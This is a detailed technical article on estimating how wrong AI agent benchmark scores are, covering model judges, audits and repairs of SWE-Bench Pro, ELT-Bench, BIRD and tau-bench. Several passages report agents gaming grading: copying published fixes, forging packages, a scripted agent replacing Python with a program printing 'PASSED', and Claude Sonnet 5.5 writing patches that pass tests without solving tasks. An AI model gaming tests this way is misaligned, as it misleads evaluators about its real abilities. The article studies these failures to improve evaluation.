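The 15.5-point average can't be right for every model. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's standard run, and adding 15.5 points would give 102.6%. It failed only 12.9% of its runs, so at most 12.9% of its runs could have been wrongly marked as failures.

Estimates for single models are even less certain than the average, because each rests on about 90 runs. At that sample size, 19% is 17 runs and 28% is 25. Using the *ClawsBench* correlation, the margin of error on each estimate is about 12 points, so the spread among the GPT-5 variants could easily be due to chance.

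### Correcting for the judge's own mistakes

When a language model replaces human reviewers, its mistakes also affect the net error. If we know how accurate the model is, we can correct for its mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Let *s* be the share of correct work that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of wrong work that it rejects. If the true solve rate is *T*, the judge accepts *s* × *T* of the runs rightly and (1 − *r*) × (1 − *T*) wrongly. The sum of these is *J*, the share of all runs that the judge accepts. Solving for *T* gives:

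**T = (J + r − 1) ÷ (s + r − 1)**

The net error is then the reported score minus *T*. In the worked example, the reported score was 70% and the reviewers' verdicts implied a solve rate of 70.6%. If the reviewer had been a model judge, its accuracy would change the answer like this:

| Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | True solve rate | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70.6% | −0.6 |
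| 95% | 100% | 74.3% | −4.3 |
| 100% | 90% | 67.3% | +2.7 |
| 95% | 90% | 71.3% | −1.3 |

Even if the judge is right at least 90% of the time, a small error in either direction is larger here than the net error itself. If the judge accepts a tenth of the wrong work, the estimate changes sign. In the last row, the two kinds of judge error partly offset each other, just as wrong passes and wrong failures can.

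Datacurve's result is more robust because the gap between the benchmark's pass rate and the judge's acceptance rate is larger. Suppose the agents in its audit passed 55% of their runs, which would mean the judge accepted 70.5%. If the judge accepted a tenth of the wrong work and all the correct work, the net error would shrink from −15.5 to about −12 points. The judge would have to accept about a third of all wrong work for the net error to be zero.

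To use the formula, people have to measure *s* and *r* by checking the judge on some runs, and this adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes it. In the worked example, if people find that the judge is right on 95 of 100 runs with correct work and 90 of 100 with wrong work, the uncertainty in those two rates alone adds about four points either way. Having the model judge more runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a weaker judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects only 70% of wrong ones, it can take about 200 human-checked answers to get an interval narrower than ten points.

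The correction can also make the estimate worse. It divides by *s* + *r* − 1, so a mistake in the judge's measured accuracy matters more when the judge is weak. For a judge with rates of 70% and 60%, the divisor is 0.3, and a three-point mistake in one of the rates can move the solve rate by up to ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this and about using one measured accuracy for several models. Suppose two agents both solve half of the tasks, but the judge accepts 10% of the first agent's wrong work and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second explains its work more convincingly. The judge would score the second agent five points higher, and applying the same correction to both would not remove the gap.

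The runs used to check the judge have to resemble the runs it will grade. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested graders on work of known quality, such as a reference solution, an empty patch, and the reference solution with one line missing. These tests expose a bad grader, but agents make subtler mistakes. In *Back to Basics*, the model judge accepted 97.8% of human demonstrations and rejected every empty run, but it did worse on agents' runs. The human reviewer agreed with the judge in 34 of the 36 cases where it passed a run that the programmed checks failed, but in only 5 of the 24 cases where it failed a run that the checks passed.

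If Datacurve's judge were equally reliable, nearly all the failures it labeled wrong would be wrong, but only about a fifth of the passes it labeled wrong would be. The net error would then be about −21 points instead of −15.5. The reliability figures come from a different judge on very different tasks, so −21 isn't a corrected estimate. Still, the judge's mistakes could make the true gap larger or smaller, and a human check of a few dozen disagreements would help show which.

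### What remains when only one side was checked

Most audits look mainly at either passes or failures. OpenAI, for example, concentrated on tasks that models failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs from five benchmarks, all graded as failures, and acknowledges that it can't estimate wrong passes.

Checking only the passes or only the failures still limits the net error, because the mistakes among the unchecked runs can't outnumber those runs. If only the passes were checked, for example, anywhere from none to all of the failures could have been scored wrongly.

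| Runs checked | Lowest net error | Highest net error | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only | P × u − (1 − P) | P × u | −21.6 to +8.4 |
| Failures only | −(1 − P) × v | P − (1 − P) × v | −9.0 to +61.0 |

The range is always as wide as the share of runs that nobody checked. For an agent that scores 90%, checking only the passes leaves a range of 10 points, while checking only the failures leaves a range of 90 points. Checking the passes therefore narrows down a strong agent's net error much more, although reviewers often start with the failures because there are fewer of them.

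An audit of passes alone can sometimes show the direction of the net error. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in about 55% of all its runs and failed 12.9%. Under the no-lookup standard, its score was therefore at least 42 points too high, even if every failed run contained correct work.

The range narrows under the mild assumption that passes contain correct work at least as often as failures do. The true solve rate is the average of the share of correct work among passes and the share among failures, weighted by the size of each group. Under this assumption, it is therefore at most the share among passes and at least the share among failures. In the worked example, 88% of the checked passes were correct, so an evaluator who checked only passes would know that the true solve rate was at most 88% and the net error at least −18 points. An evaluator who checked only failures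 and found 30% of them correct would know that the true solve rate was at least 30% and the net error at most +40 points.

In METR's study of maintainers, about 58% of runs passed the tests, and about 23% both passed and were accepted by maintainers, before adjustment. From the passes alone, the net error under the maintainer standard lies between −7 and +35 points. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches. If we assume they would accept failed patches no more often than that, the lower limit rises to about +19. This assumption seems safe for SWE-bench Verified, but it could fail on a benchmark where agents pass mainly by taking shortcuts and the tests reject most honest work.

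## Repairing a benchmark and scoring agents again

Evaluators can also estimate the net error by repairing the benchmark and running the same agents on both versions. They correct the tests and instructions that cause good work to fail, close the shortcuts, and strengthen the tests that accept bad work. If the repair removes every fault and changes nothing else, the old score minus the new one is the net error of the old benchmark.

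A repair usually does change something else. Each score is the true solve rate plus the net error, so the difference between the two versions has two parts:

**new score − old score = change in true solve rate + change in net error**

Suppose an agent's score rises from 60% to 70% after a repair. The old score may have been ten points too low. Or it may have been five points too low, and the agent gained the other five because the new instructions made the tasks easier. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

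### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Scale AI and Reflection AI published in October 2026, shows how much work a repair takes. Of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 391, discarded 89, and made no task-specific change to the other 251. They apply a strict form of the instruction standard, under which a task is valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails.

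To find the faults, they had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed what the agent flagged. They also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two harnesses, and had a language model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. A team of 23 engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks flagged by the two searches, or about two hours per task. A final review of the whole set led to edits on 340 more tasks, and for 223 of these the edits changed only files that control the grading.

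The engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution implements it. They never loosened a test to fit the instructions. If a test was wrong, they discarded the task.

One repaired task comes from vuls, a security scanner. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac, including some whose names the scanner can't read. The original instructions said to use the name of the application's folder for those, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions say to remove the `.app` ending.

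To check an edit like this, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that a person can solve the task from the instructions, but weaker evidence that the tests accept every valid solution, because the engineer tried only one.

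### Which way the faults pushed the scores

Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 repaired or discarded tasks by their main fault. Grouping the faults by direction gives:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Grader or environment fault | 228 | 19 | 247 |
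| **Can make correct work fail** | **357** | **46** | **403** |
| Instructions give away the tests or solution | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| **Can let incomplete work pass, or give the answer away** | **19** | **37** | **56** |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| **All** | **391** | **89** | **480** |

About 84% of these tasks had faults that can lower a score and 12% had faults that can raise one. The split is approximate because Dan and colleagues count each task once, even if it had several faults. Their category for weak tests also includes some tests that check incidental details and could reject correct work.

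The table also leaves out the shortcuts that Dan and colleagues closed for every task. They removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access, and they don't count either step as a repair to a particular task. The 56 tasks are therefore far from a full list of the ways to get an undeserved pass.

Dan and colleagues also treated the two groups differently. They kept 357 of the 403 unfair tasks, repairing 223 by changing only the files that control the grading and the rest by editing the instructions. The tasks with weak tests needed stronger ones, but the engineers added only one check and discarded the other 33 tasks in this group. One of these, from the Flipt project, asks for a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

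### Why 403 faulty tasks are not 403 lost solves

Not all 403 faults made every run fail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73% even after Cursor closed off the published fixes, but the other 328 tasks make up only 45% of the original benchmark. At least 28 points of its score must therefore have come from the 403 tasks.

Many of the faults affect only some runs. For example, the original grader for the Go projects ran all of a project's tests, not just the ones that counted. Sometimes this used up the memory or time, so a correct patch failed when it would have passed at other times. Likewise, a weak test doesn't raise the score of an agent that does the whole job.

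Working out how many points a fault changes a score by requires results from actual runs, and Dan and colleagues give these for only a few repairs. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together lost 44 runs to conflicts like the one in the Flipt task, or 3% of their runs if each model attempted all 731 tasks once. If some of those patches were also faulty, wrong failures would make up less than 3%.

They also tracked results on 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every agent configuration they ran had failed the same 18 of these tasks. Afterward, all of the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18, which is about two percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. The full effect is probably larger, since they edited the instructions of about 167 of the tasks they kept, according to their table.

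### What closing off the answers took away

In the same project, Dan and colleagues found a large error in the other direction. When they blocked GitHub, one frontier model lost 114 of the 351 solves it had copied from the site. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, the lost solves amount to 15.6 points, close to the 14-point fall that Cursor measured for Claude Opus 4.8.

The true inflation may be somewhat smaller, because on a second attempt an agent will by chance fail some tasks it solved the first time. It may also solve some it failed before, but Dan and colleagues don't report those.

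The points that the repairs added can't be subtracted from the points that the block took away, because the 15.6 points come from one unnamed model, the 44 runs from two others, and the 15 repaired tasks from a partial sample of the repairs. Models also differ in how often they look for the answer. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5 on the repaired tasks, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. Even if it would have failed all 32 without that access, its score would have fallen by only five points.

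Closing off the network also meant that agents could no longer download software packages that several tasks need. Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling sometimes forged a package instead. The original harness would have accepted the result because it graded each patch in the environment where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues now apply the patch to a fresh copy of the environment, and the forgeries they found failed there. In a test of the old arrangement, a scripted agent passed without editing any source code by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED".

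SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a rival repair, comes closer to measuring score changes in both directions. Its developers blocked a list of websites, hid the test files and refined 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures after the developers blocked the leaks, and 15 failures became passes. That is a net loss of 171 solves, or 23 points if the model attempted all 731 tasks.

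The loss shows how much one model's score depended on access to the answers, which matters most under the no-lookup standard. It does not give a net error under the instruction standard, which counts a copied fix as a solve if it does what the instructions ask. Some of the 186 may also be wrongly scored as failures, an error that copying the fix had hidden.

### Scores after the repair

Dan and colleagues ran 11 systems on the 642 tasks of V2, and the scores ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, failing only four tasks. Each task was passed by at least one system, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. The results show that the tests can be passed without network access, though some of the passes could be undeserved.

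These scores are much higher than the ones companies reported for the original benchmark. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model family, gives scores of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.4% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, lists scores that Anthropic reported for two of the other systems.

| System | Original, 731 tasks | V2, 642 tasks | Difference |
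|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% | +30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% | +29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% | +30.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% | +22.4 |

At face value, the original scores were 22 to 31 points too low. But the two columns come from different evaluators, and the companies may have used different harnesses, effort settings, time limits and network rules. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the conditions for its scores. CAIS found that changing the harness alone could move the scores of GPT models by 4 to 25 points, so a different harness could account for much of the gap.

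Better-matched scores don't seem to exist. Scale AI keeps a leaderboard for the original benchmark of Deng and colleagues, where most models run under the same limits, but as of October 2026 it included none of the 11 systems. Morph found no original score for five of them, including Claude Opus 5. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task while looking for faults, but they don't publish the totals. Readers therefore can't work out the net shift from this release.

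Discarding tasks can't be the main reason the score rose. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score is equivalent to about 472 solved tasks. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, it would have scored 73.5% on the other 642, nine points higher than the score OpenAI reported. On V2 it solved 613, at least 141 more. Some of that gain probably comes from removing wrong failures, since closing the network should have lowered the score if it had any effect, but we don't know how much.

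The table also suggests that a single correction wouldn't work for every model. The four original scores are within two points of each other, but on V2, Haiku 5.5 is eight points behind Sol. That gap may be a real difference that the original benchmark missed, or it may come from the harnesses, since on V2 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and Haiku 5.5 ran in a simpler one.

### What a matched comparison would still mix together

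Running the same agents under the same rules on both versions would remove the differences in harness and network access, but four other problems would remain.

Of the 89 tasks that V2 leaves out, 46 had faults that can cause correct work to fail and 37 had faults that can help an agent pass. Removing the first kind tends to raise a score, and removing the second tends to lower it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 46 and passed the other 43, dropping all 89 would have raised its score by about two points. An evaluator can easily avoid this effect by calculating both the old and new scores on the 642 tasks that remain.

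Clearer instructions can remove wrong failures, but they can also raise an agent's true solve rate by making the task easier. In the vuls task, an agent that reported `Sample.app` had followed the original instructions, so its failure was a wrong failure and the repair removed it. But the new instructions also spell out which fields to leave empty when the scanner can't read them, so an agent that would have filled those fields with the wrong text now gets them right.

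It is hard to clarify a task without helping the agent too much. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, researchers repaired SWE-Gym tasks by adding missing requirements to the text. They kept a repair only if two language models found that it didn't reveal the solution and the repaired task then passed a new audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts (31%) met both conditions. The original SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. In a task from Tutanota, an email service, the instructions told the agent which function to edit and which block of code to change. In V2, they describe only how the software should behave.

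Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the published fixes are older than the models they tested, so some models may remember them. Remembering a fix can help an agent on both versions of the benchmark, so it may raise both scores without changing the difference between them much.

More effort went into finding wrong failures than wrong passes, so the new scores are probably higher than an even-handed repair would have made them. One of the two searches looked only at failed runs, which makes sense because tasks with unfair tests should show up among the failures. Dan and colleagues also chose 51 tasks for a separate Hard set because at least two of five model families had failed them, and they edited the instructions of 39 of these in the final review. Across all 642 tasks, they edited the instructions of about a quarter.

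Scores can also rise by luck when repairs start from failed tasks. If an agent solves certain tasks half the time, it will pass about half of the ones it just failed when it tries them again, even if nobody changes them. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses and attributed 65% of the variation in results to differences between runs that the task, model and harness didn't explain. Luck could explain a good part of a gain that rests on one failed run and one successful one, but not the 15 tasks that every earlier configuration had failed and every frontier system then solved.

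An evaluator could separate most of these effects by comparing four scores for the same agent, all on the tasks that both versions contain:

1. The original tasks, with the original access to published fixes.
2. The original tasks, with that access closed off.
3. The patches from the second step, graded again with the repaired grader.
4. New runs on the repaired tasks, under the same access rules as the second step.

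The change from the first score to the second comes from Cursor's sealed re-run. The change from the second to the third comes entirely from the grader, because the patches are the same. The last change reflects both the removal of wrong failures and any help from the clearer text. To separate those two effects, reviewers would have to judge a sample of the old patches against the old instructions. Running each task several times at each step would reduce the effect of luck.

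### Wrong solutions that V2 still accepts

The repair left many weak tests in place. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write patches that passed V2's tests without solving the tasks. It made two attempts at each of 100 sampled tasks, one with the information an agent would have and one with access to the tests as well. A passing patch counted as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

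The attacks succeeded on 23 of the 100 tasks. One of these tasks was to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the patch rejected only the two arguments that appear in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the audit couldn't determine whether it was wrong. Language models judged which patches were wrong, and no human checked their judgments.

With a sample of 100, the true share of tasks open to this attack could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. A share of 23% would be about 150 of V2's 642 tasks, although Dan and colleagues had listed only 34 of the original 731 under weak tests. An attacker trying to beat a test will find weaknesses that a reader misses. The count also depends on the attacker. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the same audit found passing patches that it judged wrong on 22% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them and on 58% when Sonnet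 5.5 did, although some of those patches may be valid alternatives to the reference solution.

But an agent in a scored run is usually trying to solve the task, and if it writes a correct patch for the security option, it deserves to pass.

On DeepSWE, the audit's attacks succeeded on 9 of the 112 tasks, or 8%. The audit also checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Counting another 15 uncertain patches as wrong would raise the rate to 2.0%. Even that may be too low, because the check left out tasks that the audit had already fixed. A separate project, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, using different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. The true rate of wrong passes on DeepSWE is therefore still in dispute.

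The audit also tested whether weak tests raise scores in practice. Across 134 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, agents passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But nearly all of that gap is no longer evidence of undeserved passes once the comparison accounts for how easy the tests are to pass, whether the work is good or bad. Combining three rounds of attacks showed some sign of an additional effect, which the audit describes as real but modest.

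On V2, the audit attacked the tasks but didn't review the patches that the 11 systems submitted. Even a low rate of wrong passes would make Claude Opus 5's score too high. It failed only four tasks, so wrong failures can have lowered its score by at most 0.6 points. If 0.9% of its passes were wrong, as in the DeepSWE check, its score of 99.4% would be between 0.3 and 0.9 points too high. Haiku 5.5 failed 12.8% of the tasks, so its score could be too low even if several percent of its passes were wrong.

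## Why the direction of the error differs between benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from coding benchmarks built on GitHub fixes. On other kinds of benchmark, researchers' corrections have raised some agents' scores by about 20 points and lowered others by more than 30. The direction of the error depends largely on which outcomes the grader accepts and how often agents produce the ones it gets wrong.

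### A grader that accepts only one format

ELT-Bench tests whether an agent can build a data pipeline. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must copy data from several sources into a central database and write code that turns the data into finished tables. The benchmark has 203 of these tables, with about 12 columns each. The grader compares every column with a stored version, and a table passes only if all of its columns match.

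Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, ran SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks, but only 46 of the 203 tables (22.7%) passed. They then examined the 660 columns that didn't match. For each one, Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a query that reproduced the stored column. It found one for 630 of the 660, and a data engineer reviewed all of its reports. They blamed the agent for 442 of the mismatches and the benchmark for the other 218:

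- **Correct values in another form (156 columns).** One column is described as a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave Aruba's as 0.0441, but the stored value is 4.41, and the same factor of 100 separates all 178 values in the column.
- **Ambiguous descriptions (32 columns).** A football table asks for wins in "the 2010 season", but seasons span two years. The agent chose 2009/2010, and the stored answer uses 2010/2011.
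- **Stored values that nobody could derive (30 columns).** One column marks posts by "the most influential user". The stored version marks the posts of two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, although another user has a score above 87,000.

To correct the benchmark, Zanoli and colleagues changed the comparison to accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 columns with unreliable values. They kept the ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle vague requests. SWE-Agent then passed 66 tables (32.5%), and the score of a second, simpler agent rose from 20.2% to 32.5%.

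Both changes could only raise a score, because the new comparison accepts everything the old one did and removing a column makes a table easier to pass. With the new comparison alone, SWE-Agent passed 61 tables, so 15 of the 20 extra passes came from accepting equivalent formats. The other five depended on removing columns that no agent could reasonably have matched.

The audit provides little evidence about wrong passes. Three engineers checked 15 columns that had matched and found them all correct. But they saw the stored values next to the agent's, so a column with the same mistake in both would have looked fine. Assuming the 20 extra tables were the only wrong failures, SWE-Agent's net error could range from −9.9 points if all its passes were right to +12.8 if they were all wrong. A figure near −9.9 is more likely, because an agent rarely matches a dozen columns by accident.

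Some correct columns are probably still marked as failures too. The engineers checked 15 of the 474 columns that the new comparison still rejects, and judged at least seven equivalent to the stored version. Zanoli and colleagues had attributed most of the 474 rejections to errors by the agent.

### When the agent and the answer key make the same mistake

BIRD also compares results with a stored answer, but its errors go in both directions. The agent receives an English question about a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the agent's query and a stored one, and the agent passes if the results match.

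Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD questions they audited and in 62.8% of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a similar benchmark. In seven of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the agent has to strip quotation marks from its output, though the question never mentions this.

To measure how errors in the BIRD benchmark affect scores, researchers drew 100 questions at random from a larger BIRD set and corrected 48 of them. Most corrections were to the stored query, but some were to the question, the background information or the data. They then ran 16 agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the average score rose by 8.4 points. Twelve agents improved and four got worse. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%, and SFT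 CodeS-15B lost the most, falling from 56% to 52%.

Errors in the stored queries explain many of the cases where a correct answer was marked wrong. On 12 questions, the grade for CHESS's answer changed from wrong to right after Jin and Zhu corrected only the stored query, and 11 of those answers matched the corrected version. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten to tell the database to count each item only once.

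The same omission also caused wrong passes. On two questions, SFT CodeS-15B failed to follow the same instruction as the annotator, so its wrong answer matched the wrong key. Other wrong passes occurred because the test data didn't expose the mistake. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The lap times are stored as text, so a query that sorts them without converting them puts "11:00" before "2:00". No lap in the original data was long enough to reveal this error, so Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap. They made changes like this for six of the 100 questions.

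Not every changed answer had been misgraded, because Jin and Zhu also rewrote some of the questions. Of the 13 answers that SFT CodeS-15B lost, ten were on examples where Jin and Zhu had revised the question or its background information as well as the stored query. A new question can change what the agent gets right, as can the repaired instructions in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The agents also ran again, so chance affected the results too.

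A sample of 100 questions is small for judging a single agent. For an agent with the average changes, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +18 points. Averaging over 16 agents reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each agent had answered different questions, because they all answered the same ones.

The two agents that had ranked highest on the original questions, Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, each lost 14 answers, the most of any agent, and fell to 7th and 11th place. This may be because researchers use this part of BIRD to develop their agents, so a carefully tuned agent could reproduce the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

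### Opposite errors on the same customer-service benchmark

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a company's database. The grader runs the reference solution on the database and checks whether the result matches the agent's version. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. Two audits of τ-bench runs found large errors in opposite directions, both caused by how a harness connected to the grader.

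Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined τ-bench's airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes scores and saved runs for many agents. HAL had run nine models in two harnesses, one written for τ-bench and one for general use. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, scores were 13 points lower with the general harness. One possible explanation is that a general-purpose agent does worse on a specialised benchmark.

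τ-bench runs its grader only when a conversation ends. The general harness often sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer didn't reply with the signal that ends the conversation. The grader checked only 51% of this harness's runs, compared with 98% of the other harness's, and HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs from the saved actions, without rerunning any agents, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two harnesses disappeared.

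These are wrongly scored as failures even if success is defined as passing the hidden tests. Under that definition, the net error is zero only if the harness runs the tests.

Some of the recovered passes, however, are weak evidence that the agent solved the task. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, where an agent satisfies the state check by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in 23 of the newly passed runs, so fewer than a third of the roughly 80 runs behind the 13-point rise are clearly solved tasks. If only those 23 runs deserved to pass, the loss would be about four points instead of 13.

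HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and now describe the general harness's scores as a lower bound. Liu also found that HAL's saved records often list the reference solution's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 cases, the agent used no tools, but the record lists the complete correct sequence of actions. A reviewer who searched these records for runs wrongly marked as failures could easily credit an agent with work it never did.

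Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an error in the other direction in 4,320 saved runs on 30 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The grader resets the database to carry out the reference solution and doesn't restore the agent's version. The benchmark's own software isn't affected, because it records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's harness scored each run again after the conversation had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. The grader therefore compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

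Chen replayed every saved action on a clean database and compared the results. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 passes became failures and no failure became a pass. The replay looks reliable because it exactly reproduced all 33,402 saved tool responses. The fall is also large compared with its uncertainty, which is about ten points either way after Chen accounts for results on the same task tending to be similar.

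Every change was in the same direction because swapping the agent's result for the correct one can only help the agent. The replay doesn't change the check on the agent's messages, so any wrong failures from that check would remain. The error ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points across agents, and the agent with the highest original score dropped to third.

Re-grading old runs can create new errors as well as remove them. One release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and the models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points. On the telecom tasks, the re-grading software misread how four sets of runs had been recorded and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those runs fell by 59 to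 82 points, but the output looked normal.

### What an agent can score without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they check outcomes, and seven had faults in how they set up tasks. Most of the effects they measured make scores too high:

| Benchmark | Type of task | What they found |
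|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Scores are 31 points too high because the tests use too narrow a range of inputs |
| WebArena | Using websites | Scores are 5.2% too high because of faults in text matching |

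The first two results show what an idle or dishonest agent could score, not how inaccurate an honest agent's score is. However, the 38% is higher than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o, so a score in that range isn't evidence of skill. The KernelBench figure is closer to an estimate of the upward error, because it describes code that agents wrote and the tests accepted.

Zhu and colleagues also list errors that lower scores. Earlier research had found that unstated assumptions about the format of an answer lowered scores by 5.3%. Another analysis reported that limits on how often agents could contact WebArena's websites had stopped them from finishing tasks. WebArena can therefore give bad answers too much credit and also prevent good agents from finishing tasks.

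Chen's audit includes three simple checks for both kinds of grader error. The grader must fail an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing, pass the reference solution, and pass an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer. The first check can reveal wrong passes, and the other two can reveal wrong failures. None of them needs a model, so running them before a benchmark's release takes little compute. They wouldn't have found HAL's error, because HAL's grader worked properly whenever it ran.

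### What happens when evaluators drop the doubtful tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to search benchmarks for faulty tasks. The model reads each task's instructions, environment and grader, and in a second mode it also reads saved runs. Without saved runs, it found a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings. They agreed with 92% of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified that also used saved runs.

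Wang, Bianchi and colleagues then recalculated leaderboard scores on five benchmarks without the tasks that had been flagged as faulty using saved runs. Dropping tasks with either major or minor faults raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and about 12.8 points on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark. The top entry on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they dropped only the tasks with major faults.

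It is tempting to read these rises as the points that wrong failures had taken away, but they don't measure that. The size of the rise follows from three numbers:

**rise in score = share of tasks dropped × (pass rate on the kept tasks − pass rate on the dropped tasks)**

This formula doesn't depend on whether the grades were right. The top entry's recalculated score is consistent with about 393 tasks remaining after 107 were dropped. The entry would then have passed about 357 of the remaining tasks and 39 of the dropped ones. Its score would rise by the same 11.6 points whether its work on the other 68 dropped tasks was all correct or all wrong.

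In Aggarwal and Hu's study of SWE-bench Verified, dropping the tasks with overly strict tests would have raised the average leaderboard entry's score by about 13 points, but regrading the same patches with looser tests raised it by at most nine. As with unsolvable tasks, dropping faulty tasks overcorrects when they are also harder than the rest.

Dropping tasks can also hide errors. If an audit removes some tasks with lenient tests and some with strict ones, the effects on the score can cancel, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the net error was zero.

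The method is better at showing how much a ranking depends on doubtful tasks. The top three entries on SWE-bench Verified kept their places under both rules, but others moved by up to eight places when tasks with minor faults were also dropped. An evaluator can reasonably trust the order at the top more than the order in the middle. The calculation also takes little work, because it doesn't require new runs or a review of patches.

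### Which design features go with which direction

The cases suggest six features that an evaluator could look for before checking any runs:

| Design feature | Usual effect on the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on one author's solution | Too low | They can require details that the task never mentions |
| Exact comparison with a stored answer | Too low | A correct answer can fail because of its form, or because the key is wrong |
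| Runs that the grader never checks | Too low | The harness stores them as failures |
| State checks that an idle or careless agent can satisfy | Too high | The right final state doesn't prove that the agent did the work |
| Lenient tests or judges | Too high | They check only part of what the task requires |
| Open access to answers | Too high | An agent can pass by copying |

Several findings from Auto Benchmark Audit fit the table. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent has to set up Windows on a virtual computer. The test sends keystrokes through a file at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which the reference solution uses but which isn't in the instructions. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, includes a fresco that Fra Angelico painted for a convent, but the stored answer is that he painted it for a royal palace, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. In the other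 direction, a task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, requires the agent to name three researchers who match a description. The grader checks only two of the names and doesn't check where those people work, so an agent could pass with the wrong people.

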